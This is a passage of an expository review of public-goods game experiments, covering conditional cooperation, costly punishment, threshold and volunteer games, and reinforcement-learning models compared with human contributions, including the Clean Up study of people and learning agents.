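| Gives more when others give more | 22 (50%) | 8.4 |
| Gives nothing whatever others do | 13 (30%) | 2.0 |
| Gives more up to a point, then less | 6 (14%) | 9.0 |
| Other patterns | 3 (7%) | 12.7 |

The first group are conditional cooperators. Only four of them matched the others' average contribution exactly, and most gave a little less. In their tables, 12% of the entries were above the others' average.

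The results from this small sample of 44 students at one university have held up well in replications. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations in total. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave the same positive amount whatever others gave.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this mixture of people could explain why contributions decline. Suppose that conditional cooperators give 10 tokens in the first round. In each later round, those in some groups match the average that their fellow members gave in the previous round, while those in other groups give 80% of it.

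| Group of four | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who match | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four who give 80% | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Three who match, one free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Three who give 80%, one free rider | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The figures show how much each conditional cooperator contributes. Either a single free rider or a tendency to give slightly less than others is enough to start a decline. If 30% of people are free riders, about three quarters of randomly formed groups of four contain at least one. Real contributions fall more slowly than those in the last three rows, as they would if people adjusted their expectations gradually.

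Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) tested this explanation in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. They used tables of this kind to predict each participant's contributions in a separate experiment, given what that participant expected the others to contribute. They concluded that contributions decline because people are on average imperfect conditional cooperators. The decline therefore doesn't require anyone's preferences to change.

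Researchers still dispute the role of learning, however. Burton-Chellew and West argue that many people contribute at first because they misunderstand the game. They point out that people contribute similar amounts when the other players are computers, which cannot benefit from the money. All 44 students in the 2001 experiment had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs, but some may still have misunderstood the game.

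The tables are useful for studying specialisation because everyone answers the same questions. In a repeated game, one person may give less than another only because their group was less generous, even if both follow the same policy. Differences in the tables can't come from other players' behaviour, so conditional cooperators and free riders do have different policies. But these aren't complementary roles like those of a cleaner and a harvester, because the group gains nothing from having a free rider.

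### Paying to punish

Yaman and colleagues justified the compulsory sanctions in their village simulations with evidence that people punish free riders at their own expense. Much of that evidence comes from public-goods experiments with a second stage, in which participants see what each group member contributed and can pay to reduce another's earnings.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that people punished free riders heavily even when punishing brought them no material benefit. They punished a member more heavily the further that member's contribution fell below the group's standard.

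In a later experiment, reported in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003), Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that participants never met the same person twice. This made it harder to explain punishment as an investment in a partner's future cooperation. Participants played six rounds with punishment and six without. Cooperation flourished when punishment was possible and broke down when it was not. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to negative emotions towards free riders.

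The design matters because a selfish person may have reason to punish in a fixed group. In the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, a lone free rider earns 12 tokens more than it would by contributing. If each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from its target, as in this experiment, one other member can cancel that advantage by spending 4 tokens. If the free rider then contributes 20 tokens in the next round, the punisher gets 8 tokens back, a net gain of 4. When groups change every round, those 8 tokens go to someone else.

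Punishment is less clearly good for the group. In this example it destroys 16 tokens, 12 from the free rider and 4 from the punisher, while full cooperation adds only 12 tokens per round to the group's total. The group therefore needs two rounds of full cooperation to end up better off. If the free rider doesn't change, or others have to punish them repeatedly, the group may never make up the loss.

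Alsobay and Rand (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game and collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 people in 360 conditions. Punishment consistently increased contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction, depending on the condition. Its effectiveness in longer games depended on whether the group could communicate. Statistical models trained on the data predicted the outcomes of new experiments better than laypeople or experts did.

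Varying many features at once also addresses a problem Ledyard raised three decades earlier. He counted at least twelve choices in the design of even the simplest public-goods experiment, including whether people sit face to face and how the experimenter announces the results. For each choice, at least one study had found an effect on contributions. Two experiments that disagree may therefore differ in several ways, and neither can establish what punishment does in general.

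Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, classified 628 people by how they contributed and how they punished. The two matched for most people, but a sizeable share of free riders punished others for free riding, and some conditional cooperators never punished anyone. Different people in a group can thus provide the good and enforce contributions without anyone assigning these roles.

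Groups can also sustain contributions without fines. Chaudhuri's survey *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (2010) describes alternatives that include expressing disapproval, passing on advice and putting similar people in the same group. Grouping similar people fits the calculation above, since conditional cooperators who fully match each other can keep up their contributions if their group has no free riders.

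### Reaching a threshold

In a threshold game, people have to guess what the others will do. In an experiment by Suleiman and Rapoport that Ledyard reports, five people had 5 tokens each, and each received a reward of 10 if the group reached its threshold. The researchers gave no feedback between trials, so people could not correct their guesses.

| Threshold | Equal share per person | Average contribution per person | Groups that succeeded |
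|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.65 | 85% |
| 15 | 3 | 3.30 | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.65 | 39% |

People gave more when the threshold was higher, but their contributions rose less than the threshold did. They gave more than an equal share at the lowest threshold, which protected the group against one or two low contributions, but less than an equal share at the highest. When the researchers repeated the experiment with unequal endowments of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 tokens, success rates were 80%, 65% and 12%, from the lowest threshold to the highest. The total endowment was unchanged, but an equal share of the highest threshold was now more than the poorest member had.

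In related experiments, people contributed more when they could choose any amount than when they had to give everything or nothing, perhaps because choosing the amount let them split the cost equally.

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues changed the payoffs in a seven-person game to find out why people don't contribute when contributions are all-or-nothing. Each player started with $5, and if enough players gave up their $5, everyone received $10, so a contributor finished with $10 and a free rider with $15. People may keep their $5 because they fear losing it if too few others contribute, or because they would rather have $15 than $10.

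One version of the game removed the fear by refunding contributions when the group failed. Another removed the greed by giving free riders only $10 when the group succeeded. The table gives the contribution rates that Ledyard reports, followed by the chance of success if people contributed independently at those rates.

| Version | Three needed: contributed | Chance of success | Five needed: contributed | Chance of success |
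|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 79% | 64% | 51% |
| No fear (refund) | 61% | 91% | 65% | 53% |
| No greed | 86% | over 99% | 93% | 99% |

Refunds made little difference, especially when the group needed five contributors. This fits Dufwenberg and Patel's point that refunds don't help a group choose who contributes. Removing the reward for free riding made success almost certain.

However, removing greed wastes contributions when the threshold is low. When three contributors were needed, six people contributed on average. At these rates the group would earn about $70 in total, slightly less than the $72 expected under the standard rules and far less than the $90 it would earn with exactly three contributors. When five were needed, removing greed would raise the expected total from about $48 to $70. Making everyone contribute is therefore a good substitute for roles when the threshold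 is high.

Groups in the collective-risk dilemma often fail to reach their target, even though they can watch their fund grow over ten rounds and adjust their contributions. In the original experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008), each group of six had to collect €120 to protect its members' remaining money. When missing the target carried a 90% risk of losing that money, half of the groups succeeded and the others narrowly missed. At risks of 50% and 10%, groups generally fell short.

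Failure at the lower risks is easy to understand, since people could expect to keep as much or more by paying nothing. The narrow failures at 90% risk are the most expensive outcome. If a group stops at €114, each member has paid €19 on average and can expect to keep only €2.10 of the remaining €21. If each had paid another €1, they would have kept €20 for certain. These groups were willing to pay but failed to settle who would make the last contributions.

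### Taking turns and fixed volunteers

When the volunteer's dilemma is repeated, people can use earlier rounds to decide whose turn it is to volunteer. *Take one for the team!* reported that groups with equal costs took turns, while in groups with unequal costs the member with the lowest cost usually volunteered. The payoffs of the three-person game suggest why, since a volunteer normally nets 30 points while the others get 80, but a "strong" member nets 70 by volunteering.

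| Three rounds of the game | Volunteer or strong member | Each of the other two | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, one fixed volunteer | 90 | 240 | 570 |
| Equal costs, taking turns | 190 | 190 | 570 |
| Unequal costs, strong member always volunteers | 210 | 240 | 690 |
| Unequal costs, taking turns | 230 | 190 | 610 |

With equal costs, a fixed volunteer gives up 100 points compared with taking turns, and the group gains nothing. With unequal costs, the strong member gives up only 20 points, and the group gains 80. The difference in cost also makes the strong member the obvious volunteer, as it did for Diekmann's students.

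The same change in payoffs makes a fixed volunteer both more efficient and more obvious, so these results alone don't show which of the two matters to people. An experiment could separate them by marking out one member without changing anyone's costs.

Pairs of people often take turns even when fixed roles would earn the pair just as much. Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023), in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, seated 38 people in pairs across a transparent touchscreen, where they could see each other's movements. On each trial, each person chose a red or a blue target. One had learned beforehand that red paid more, the other that blue did, and both received a bonus if they chose the same colour.

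If both chose red, the person who preferred red earned 4 units and the other earned 3. If each chose their own colour, both earned 2, and if each chose the other's, both earned 1. The game posed a similar problem to the volunteer's dilemma, since the pair did best when exactly one person gave way, though it was not a public-goods game.

Nobody told the participants how to coordinate. Ten of the 19 pairs took turns, either on every trial or in longer blocks, and five settled on one person's colour. The other four failed to coordinate, and in two of these both people kept choosing their own colour. Any coordinated choice earned an average of 3.5 units per person, so taking turns could make the rewards more equal but could not raise the maximum average. Three pairs reached this maximum, two by settling on a single colour and one by taking turns.

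In interviews after the game, 14 of the 20 people who had taken turns could explain the payoffs, compared with 1 of the other 18. Understanding the payoffs may have led them to take turns, or taking turns may have shown them what each combination of choices paid.

The researchers also tested nine pairs of macaques. All of them learned to coordinate, but on a fixed colour or a fixed side of the screen. They earned about as much as the pairs of people who coordinated well. Two monkeys learned to take turns after training with a human partner, but whichever moved faster got its preferred colour, whereas people gave way voluntarily about as often as they returned to their own colour. Coordinating on a fixed colour or side therefore seems less demanding than taking turns fairly, which is consistent with how easily simple learning agents settle into unequal roles.

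Helbing and colleagues compared pairs with groups of four in their route-choice experiment and found that turn-taking becomes harder to organise as the group grows.

### Dividing up a shared task

Some experiments remove the conflict of interest, as in the simulations where agents shared a reward. Everyone wants the group to succeed, but its members have to do different things. Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, reviewed their work with three such tasks, one of which also contains a conflict over who does better.

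In Group Binary Search, each member of a group submits a number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The members can't talk, but after each attempt they learn how the total compares with the target and can adjust their numbers. If a group of five is 10 too low and every member adds 10, the total becomes 40 too high. Groups do better when some members react to the feedback while others keep their numbers the same, and large groups developed these roles spontaneously. In a threshold public-goods game, a group can overshoot in the same way when several people try to make up a shortfall at once.

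In Battles of the Exes, two former partners each want to go to the better of two coffee shops, but they also want to avoid meeting. Players who could see each other's movements and change their own direction reached fairer and more efficient outcomes than players who had to choose simultaneously. They could settle each round as it came when the difference between the shops was small, but developed more stable patterns across rounds when it was large.

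In Find the Unicorn, two people search for a unicorn that may be hidden on a grid, and lose points when they check the same squares. They can split the grid into left and right halves or top and bottom halves, or one can search everything while the other does nothing. In Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone's *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (2021), the players could not negotiate, and expected payoffs often did not favour one division over another. Most pairs still finished the game with an efficient division of labour.

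The researchers fitted a computational model to the players' choices to find out how they managed this. When a player's search happened to resemble one of the obvious divisions of the grid, the player was more likely to follow that division in the next round. For example, someone who had mostly searched the left side would be more likely to search all of it next time, which made it easier for the partner to take the right. So small accidental differences between players could grow into roles, as in the simulations of identical agents, but here the players' sense of which divisions were obvious guided the process.

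Goldstone and colleagues name five features they consider important for models of role specialisation: communication, adaptation to feedback, repulsion from what others do, planning at several levels, and modelling others' intentions. They suggest that roles emerge when each group member adjusts to complement what they expect the others to do. On this account, coordination depends on beliefs about who will do what as well as on actions. A simple Q-learner that stores one value per action has only adaptation to feedback. It can settle into a role after many rounds, but it can't predict which role its partner is about to take.

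### What the standard experiments don't record

The role experiments give people separate tasks, whereas in most linear games participants decide only how much to give. In these games, everyone has the same choices and decides at the same time, and everyone's tokens are worth the same to the group. If participants don't specialise under these conditions, that is little evidence of whether they would specialise when cleaning a river, where walking between jobs takes time.

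The information participants receive can also prevent roles from forming. In the experiments of Andreoni and of Isaac, Walker and Thomas, people learned the group's total but not who had contributed. If a member gave 50 tokens in one round and nothing in the next, the others couldn't tell that this member had taken a turn and that it was now someone else's. Punishment experiments usually show participants what each member contributed, but researchers have mostly used these data to study who punishes whom.

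Ten rounds also leave little time to establish a rotation. In a group of five where one person contributes at a time, each member would have only two turns, and a group that needed six rounds to discover the arrangement wouldn't have time to complete one cycle. The pairs in the route-choice experiment had 300 rounds. Longer games would also help distinguish a person who has taken on a lasting role from one who happened to be generous for a few rounds.

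Finally, contributions in these games have no location or duration. A player can give 10 tokens in round four, but can't go to the river early because it is getting dirty, wait for another player to leave, or look after one stretch of the bank. The transparent touchscreen recorded some of this behaviour, because players could see and respond to each other's movements within a trial. To record where and when people provide a public good, researchers need a game with a map, such as Clean Up, which groups of people have also played.

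## Learning models tested against human contributions

In the linear game, people start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give less. Many reinforcement learners do the same, because they begin by choosing at random and gradually learn that free riding earns more. People could follow this pattern for reasons other than learning from their payoffs, so researchers have tried to find out what people are responding to.

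### Two explanations for one curve

According to the conditional-cooperator account, people understand the game and are willing to do their share. They start out optimistic, then cut their contributions when others give less than they expected. According to the confused-learner account, most people want to earn money but misunderstand the game. They contribute because they wrongly think it may pay, and give less as they learn from their earnings that it doesn't.

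Standard experiments can't easily separate these accounts because participants usually see both what the others gave and what they earned. Suppose a player with 20 tokens contributes 10 in a group of four, and each contributed token returns 0.4 to every member. If the others give 10 each, the player earns 26. If they give 2 each, the player earns 16.4. Both a conditional cooperator and a payoff learner would then give less, the first because the others gave little and the second because contributing 10 tokens brought a low payoff.

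A reinforcement learner can even look like a conditional cooperator, as the title of *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) suggests. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, use a similar model, in which an agent compares its payoff $r$ with a fixed aspiration $A$. After a fairly high contribution, its expected contribution $p$ changes to

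$$p' = \begin{cases} p + (1-p)\,s & \text{if } s \ge 0,\\ p + p\,s & \text{if } s < 0,\end{cases} \qquad s = \tanh[\beta(r-A)],$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it reacts. With their settings, an agent that contributes 0.6 of its single token earns 1.72 if the others give 0.9 each, and its expected contribution rises to 0.71. If the others give only 0.1 each, it earns 0.76, and its expected contribution falls to 0.54. The agent gives more when others give more, although it has no concern for fairness and responds only to its own payoff. It is "moody" because its response also depends on what it did last. After a low contribution, a good payoff encourages it to keep contributing little.

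Kulkarni and Brunswicker judged how well their results matched human behaviour by comparing their graph with earlier ones, and chose their settings from a range in which the 2016 model was known to produce conditional cooperation. The match therefore shows that this rule can produce the pattern, but not that people use it.

### Changing what people can see

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested the two accounts by varying what groups saw after each round while keeping the rules the same. Their 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round and a return of 0.4.

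| Information after each round | Number of groups | Change in contributions per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | −1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own payoff | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | −3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their own payoffs, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. (Some of the latter saw each member's contribution and others the group average, which made no important difference.)

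The most informative comparison is between groups that saw only contributions and groups that also saw payoffs. People who understand the game can calculate payoffs from contributions, so seeing the payoffs gives them no new information. Yet showing payoffs sped up the decline in contributions by 1.5 percentage points per round (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.5). This is good evidence that many people had not worked out how much their contributions were costing them.

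Participants also played one round with three computer players before the main game and another afterwards. They knew that the computers chose at random and that their contributions would benefit nobody else. Even so, 82% contributed in the first round, giving 41% of their tokens on average. In the later round, they gave between 27% and 35%, depending on the information they had received in between, and contributions fell most among people who had seen their payoffs. Disappointment with other people can't explain this drop, because the other players in these rounds were computers.

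In a final survey, only 25% of respondents correctly answered that the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round doesn't depend on what others give. As their motive, 54% gave making as much money as possible, 28% avoiding unequal outcomes, 12% helping the group even at their own expense, and 6% making more than others.

The evidence that payoff information affects contributions is stronger than the evidence that seeing other people's contributions has no effect. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw each other's contributions than in groups that received no information, but the confidence interval runs from about 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower, which includes effects as large as that of payoff information. Payoff learning also does not easily explain why contributions fell from 47% to 29% in groups that never saw their payoffs, unless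 people calculated their payoffs or thought further about the rules. Some evidence suggests they did think further, since even people who received no information gave less to the computers the second time.

Giving to computers may not be a pure measure of confusion, either. Of the 153 people who answered the question about earnings correctly, 75 still contributed in the second computer round. Either they understood less than their answer suggests, or they had other reasons to contribute.

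Two other studies support the confused-learner account. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015), by Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, compared several behavioural rules in games with different amounts of information. A rule that tries to increase personal income explained individual behaviour best, and conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were clearer. In a study of 237 games, Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions fell faster when players' own contributions had a larger effect on their earnings, as expected if people learn from payoffs.

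### The case for social preferences

Defenders of social preferences can cite measurements made outside the repeated game. Fischbacher and Gächter predicted people's contributions from their tables of conditional contributions and their expectations of what others would contribute. Ackermann (2019), in *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, measured how people preferred to divide money between themselves and others, and asked them in every round what they expected others to contribute. Preferences and expectations together explained more than half of the variance in contributions, in both one-round and repeated games. If people contributed only because they misunderstood the game, preferences measured in a different task should do little to predict their contributions.

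A weakness of this evidence is that the predictions may depend largely on what people expect others to give. People who intend to give a lot may assume that others will too. Asking about others' contributions may also encourage people to match them, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin left such questions out of their experiment.

Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, extended the method of Fischbacher and colleagues to games with different incentives. They identified a quarter of participants as "strong" conditional cooperators and tracked how this group's strategies changed with the financial incentives.

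The restart effect that Andreoni found is also hard to explain if people are confused learners. People also give more in the first round, before they have earned anything, when the return per token is higher. An agent that starts by choosing at random can't do this, but a confused, selfish person could, because a higher return makes contributing look like a better investment.

The other side replies that selfish people would also promise in the tables to give more when others give more, if they mistakenly thought the best contribution depended on what others give, as it does in a threshold game. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's survey, 53% thought that a player who wants to maximise earnings should take others' contributions into account. That is close to the proportion of conditional cooperators in many experiments, although this doesn't show that they are the same people.

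Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the dispute as unresolved. They cite a direct challenge to the confusion account, *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), and note that many researchers attribute contributions to both confusion and social preferences. A combination of the two also best fits the results of the four information treatments, since payoff information clearly mattered but contributions also fell without it.

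### A close fit over 80 rounds

Another approach is to fit a learning model to people's choices. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001), in *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, had 48 students play 80 rounds, far more than usual. They had 50 tokens per round and played in groups of four that changed every round. Sixteen played the ordinary linear game with a return of 0.5. The others played a version in which pairs of groups competed for a prize of 208 tokens, and a group's chance of winning rose with its contributions. The winning group split the prize equally in one condition and in proportion to its members' contributions in the other.

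In equilibrium, selfish players contribute nothing in the ordinary game, 6.5 tokens when winners share the prize equally, and 45.5 when they share it in proportion. Average contributions started at about half of the endowment in the ordinary game and fell towards zero. With equal sharing they settled at about 21 tokens, and with proportional sharing they stayed high.

The researchers fitted a version of the Roth–Erev rule with three parameters: the strength of initial propensities, the rate of forgetting, and how much a good result also strengthens neighbouring contribution levels. They chose the values that minimised the mean squared difference between predicted and observed average contributions. With these values, the model closely followed the observed averages in all three conditions, including their sudden rises and falls.

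However, the formulas suggest that this fit reveals little about learning from payoffs. The model reinforces a contribution $x$ by the payoff it earned minus the lowest payoff it could have earned. If the other three players contribute $Y$ in total, the reinforcement in the ordinary game is

$$\left[50 - x + 0.5(x+Y)\right] - \left[50 - x + 0.5x\right] = 0.5\,Y .$$

The player's own contribution cancels out of the reinforcement. If the others give 60 tokens, for example, the reinforcement is 30 whether the player gave everything or nothing, so it doesn't move the modelled player towards free riding. The model can follow the decline in contributions because it updates each player's propensities using the contributions that player actually made. As people gave less, it predicted that they would continue to give less.

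The model also failed to describe individuals. Many students swung between giving nothing and giving all 50 tokens, while the model assumed the same parameters for everyone. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport acknowledge that the individual differences clearly falsify the model. Averages hide this kind of failure, because two players who alternate between 0 and 50 at opposite times average 25 in every round, as do two who always give 25.

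Arifovic and Ledyard (2004), in *Scaling Up Learning Models in Public Good Games*, compared three learning rules in games that use the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, a tax scheme meant to encourage efficient contributions. Reinforcement learning matched people poorly. Experience-weighted attraction, which also takes account of what other choices would have earned, did significantly better, but only when players had few contribution levels to choose from. Individual evolutionary learning, in which each player keeps a changing pool of possible contributions and favours those that would have done well, did not need this restriction. The last two rules let a player learn about contributions without trying them, which is a large advantage when there are many possible amounts.

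Janssen and Ahn (2006), in *Learning, signaling, and social preferences in public-good games*, used maximum likelihood to compare learning models and theories of social preferences. This method chooses the parameters that make people's observed choices most probable. The estimates suggested that players form beliefs about others and take into account that others are learning too. But Janssen and Ahn concluded that researchers still lacked a powerful method for choosing between such models.

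### Giving learners social preferences

Learning and social preferences can both affect contributions, since people may care about others and still need experience to understand the game. Cotla and Petrie (2019) combine the two explanations in *Social preferences and payoff-based learning explain contributions in repeated public goods games*, using a person's first contribution as an indication of their social preferences. A combined model can explain both why people start at different levels and why their contributions change. But a first contribution may also reflect confusion, so using it to measure preferences assumes part of what is in dispute.

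Bühren, Haarde and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences in the public goods game*, put social preferences directly into the reward of simulated agents. They used the simulation program EconSim to reproduce an experiment by Bühren and Dannenberg in which people played 24 rounds in groups of five, with 100 tokens per round and a return of 0.3. The experimenters grouped people by their earlier contributions into low, middle and high cooperators. Groups could vote for mild punishment, which cost each member 5 tokens per round and imposed a 50-token fine on anyone who contributed less than the full amount, or for severe punishment, with a cost of 20 tokens and a fine of 90.

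The agents learned with a variant of the Roth–Erev rule. Their reward was a weighted sum of up to five motives (their own payoff, equality, doing better than others, the group's welfare and giving itself), minus the cost of the punishment system. For high cooperators, the weights were 0.45 on their own payoff, 0.10 on equality, 0.20 on the group's welfare and 0.25 on giving. If all members contribute equally, so that equality plays no part, one more token contributed without punishment changes the reward by

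$$0.45 \times (-0.47) + 0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.08 .$$

The change is positive, so an agent that learns successfully will contribute nearly everything. The researchers chose the weights to make contributing attractive to high cooperators and unattractive to low ones, so producing these types is not independent evidence for the model. The punishment treatments are a better test because the weights stayed the same while the incentives changed. The table compares people's average payoffs with those of agents in the last 20 of 300 periods. The low cooperators in the table are purely selfish agents.

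| Group and punishment | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| High cooperators, none | 141 | 147 |
| High cooperators, severe | 122 | 130 |
| Middle cooperators, none | 114 | 128 |
| Low cooperators, none | 108 | 100 |
| Low cooperators, mild | 101 | 45 |
| Low cooperators, severe | 106 | 130 |

The model correctly predicts that severe punishment makes high cooperators worse off, but its predictions for low cooperators are much less accurate. Selfish agents learned to contribute everything under severe punishment, while people contributed only 84 tokens on average. Bühren and colleagues therefore added a competitive type that was also rewarded for earning more than others. These agents kept free riding despite the fines and averaged −7 tokens.

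Combining groups of selfish and competitive agents could bring the average payoff under severe punishment down to the 106 tokens that people earned. Under mild punishment, both types free ride and earn about 45 tokens, so combining them can't raise the average to the 101 that people earned.

When agents voted on punishment, their choices resembled those of people who knew their group members' earlier contributions, although the agents didn't have this information. People who didn't have it either voted differently. Bühren and colleagues describe the match as qualitative and don't compare their model statistically with a rival model. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out trust and reciprocity, and that they can't be sure people had the motives they gave the agents.

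### Inferring what people want

Hausladen and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward from people's behaviour, rather than choosing a reward and training agents on it. Their data cover 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in linear games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

They first group people by the shape of their contributions over time, together with what the rest of their group contributed. A technique called dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the time axis, so that someone who stops contributing in round three can match someone who stops in round eight. They then treat each person as an imperfect Q-learner whose state is the others' average contribution and whose action is their own. The algorithm looks for the reward function $r$ that makes the observed actions $a_t$ most probable in the observed states $s_t$:

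$$\max_r \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid s_t, r).$$

In their version, people can have more than one such reward function, or "intention", and switch between them from round to round. The researchers settled on two, which they interpret as cooperating and defecting.

In ten-round games, they found six groups of people, including persistent free riders, two kinds of steady cooperator, people whose contributions faded towards the end and people who cooperated almost fully before abruptly stopping. Averages can hide these abrupt stops. If ten people each give 20 tokens a round and one stops for good each round, the average falls smoothly by 2 tokens per round, even though nobody reduces their contributions gradually.

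The remaining group, called Switchers, often moved between the two intentions. Across all the games, they made up 628 of the 2,938 people, or 21.4%. Earlier classifications had left between 18.5% and 32% of people in categories such as "confused" or "other".

Switchers changed intentions at a rate of 39–48%, with a correlation close to zero between their choices in consecutive rounds, and responded only weakly to others. This doesn't fit turn-taking well, because someone who alternated perfectly would switch every round, making that correlation strongly negative. Hausladen and colleagues interpret the behaviour as active experimentation, but a person who tossed a coin each round would behave in much the same way.

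The statistical case for two intentions is mixed. Moving from one intention to two gave the largest improvement in the model's predictions on test data. But it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, by 75, and lower values are normally better. The six groups also explain only 29.5% of the variation in people's contribution paths, and 26.9% of people were closer to a different group than to their own.

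The proportion of Switchers was 41% in games of 7 rounds, 34% in games of 10, 10% in games of 20 and zero in games of 30. People may settle on a strategy when they have more time, but the games came from different experiments, and a lasting pattern is harder to distinguish from chance when a person makes only seven choices.

The study compares its groups with those from other classification methods, but it doesn't test its account against a learner rewarded only for the money it earns. It can't settle the dispute over whether people contribute out of kindness or confusion, because a reward function estimated from someone's choices describes those choices in either case. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that people with different motives may contribute in similar ways.

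### Learning in threshold games

Threshold games are a harder test for learning models because learners can settle on any of several outcomes. In *Discrete Public Goods*, Clemens and Reichmann (2003) studied simulated players with incomplete information. They compared contribution games, in which players lose what they gave if the group falls short of the threshold, with subscription games, which refund it. Players in the theoretical part repeatedly chose the best reply to the current situation, while the simulations used an evolutionary algorithm that favoured more successful strategies. Both methods produced striking differences between the two games.

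People in the experiments by Dawes, Orbell and colleagues responded much less to refunds. But they decided only once and had to give everything or nothing, so they could not learn the difference from experience. A proper test of the learning model would need to give people the same information as the model and a similar number of rounds.

### Ten rounds or a thousand

Differences in the number of rounds are a problem for many comparisons of this kind. Bühren and colleagues trained agents for 300 periods to reproduce a 24-round experiment. When agents also voted on punishment, they learned for 1,500 periods and then voted in another 100. The researchers compare this training phase to the instructions and practice questions that people receive.

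This makes some sense, because the agents started with no knowledge of the game. They had 101 possible contributions, from 0 to 100 tokens, and could try fewer than a quarter of them in 24 rounds. A person who has read the rules doesn't need to try both 37 and 38 tokens to know that they will have similar results.

Instructions describe the game to human participants, while agents learn through training what other agents do and which choices earn the most. By the end of training, an agent's behaviour may depend mainly on its reward. Many learning algorithms would reach the same behaviour if they maximised that reward, so a match with human contributions at this stage is poor evidence for a particular learning rule. Comparing how contributions change during learning would be more informative, if people and agents learned over a similar number of rounds.

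A higher learning rate can reduce the number of periods an agent needs to learn. If a Q-learner ignores future rewards, a rate of 0.1 moves its estimate only 41% of the way to a constant payoff after five tries, while a rate of 1 moves it all the way after one. Researchers can therefore change the shape of the learning curve considerably by choosing the rate and by deciding how many of the agent's periods count as one human round.

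Bühren and colleagues tried 21 combinations of settings on selfish agents and chose one under which the agents learned to free ride quickly and reliably. This is a reasonable way to make a simulation work, but they did not choose the settings to match how fast people learn.

A stricter test would estimate a model's parameters from some treatments and use them to predict behaviour in others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment would suit this well. Researchers could fit a combined model to the groups that saw only payoffs and the groups that saw only contributions, then check whether it predicts how fast contributions fall, and which individuals reduce them, in groups that saw both or neither.

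## The same game given to people and to learning agents

In the linear game, a learning model only has to predict how much people give. In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only if someone leaves to clean a river, so a model can also be tested on when and where people contribute. *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 120 people and two populations of 120 learning agents played Clean Up in groups of five. Hughes and colleagues reinterpreted the experiment in 2025 using the same data and statistics, so the two papers count as one study.

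The 2021 paper presents the agents as a model predicting that people organise their cleaning by taking turns rather than by dividing the river into territories. The 2025 paper puts more weight on the simpler result that people and agents both clean more when they can tell who has been cleaning. It also offers an explanation for the turn-taking.

### Two versions of the game

The participants, whose average age was 21.5, came from a university psychology department's pool. They first completed six tutorials, which used the word "dirt" for the pollution to avoid suggesting an environmental motive. Each group then played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each condition. Participants received £15 plus half a penny for each apple.

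The researchers trained one population of agents for each condition. Each agent had its own network and trained for 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, with partners drawn at random from its population. The researchers then stopped the learning and divided each population into 24 groups. Each group played seven episodes, as the human groups did in each condition.

People react more slowly than agents, so the researchers gave them a longer and more forgiving game.

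| Setting | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest probability of new apples | 0.067 | 0.03 |
| Pollution at which apple growth starts to slow | 30% | 0% |
| Pollution at which apple growth stops | 60% | 32% |
| Probability of new pollution at each step | 0.6 | 0.5 |

When pollution covers 20% of the river, for example, apples grow at the full rate in the human version but at only 38% of that rate in the agents' version. The scores of people and agents therefore can't be compared directly, but the effects of each condition on them can be.

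The human version was still a dilemma. Within a group, each extra step a person spent cleaning, relative to the group's average, was associated with eating 0.97 fewer apples than the others. But when the group's average cleaning time rose by one step, each member ate 3.69 more apples on average.

### What the players could see

In the identifiable condition, each person had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players were all lavender, and each person saw only their own bar. They could see the whole map only from its centre, and in 94% of steps part of it was out of view.

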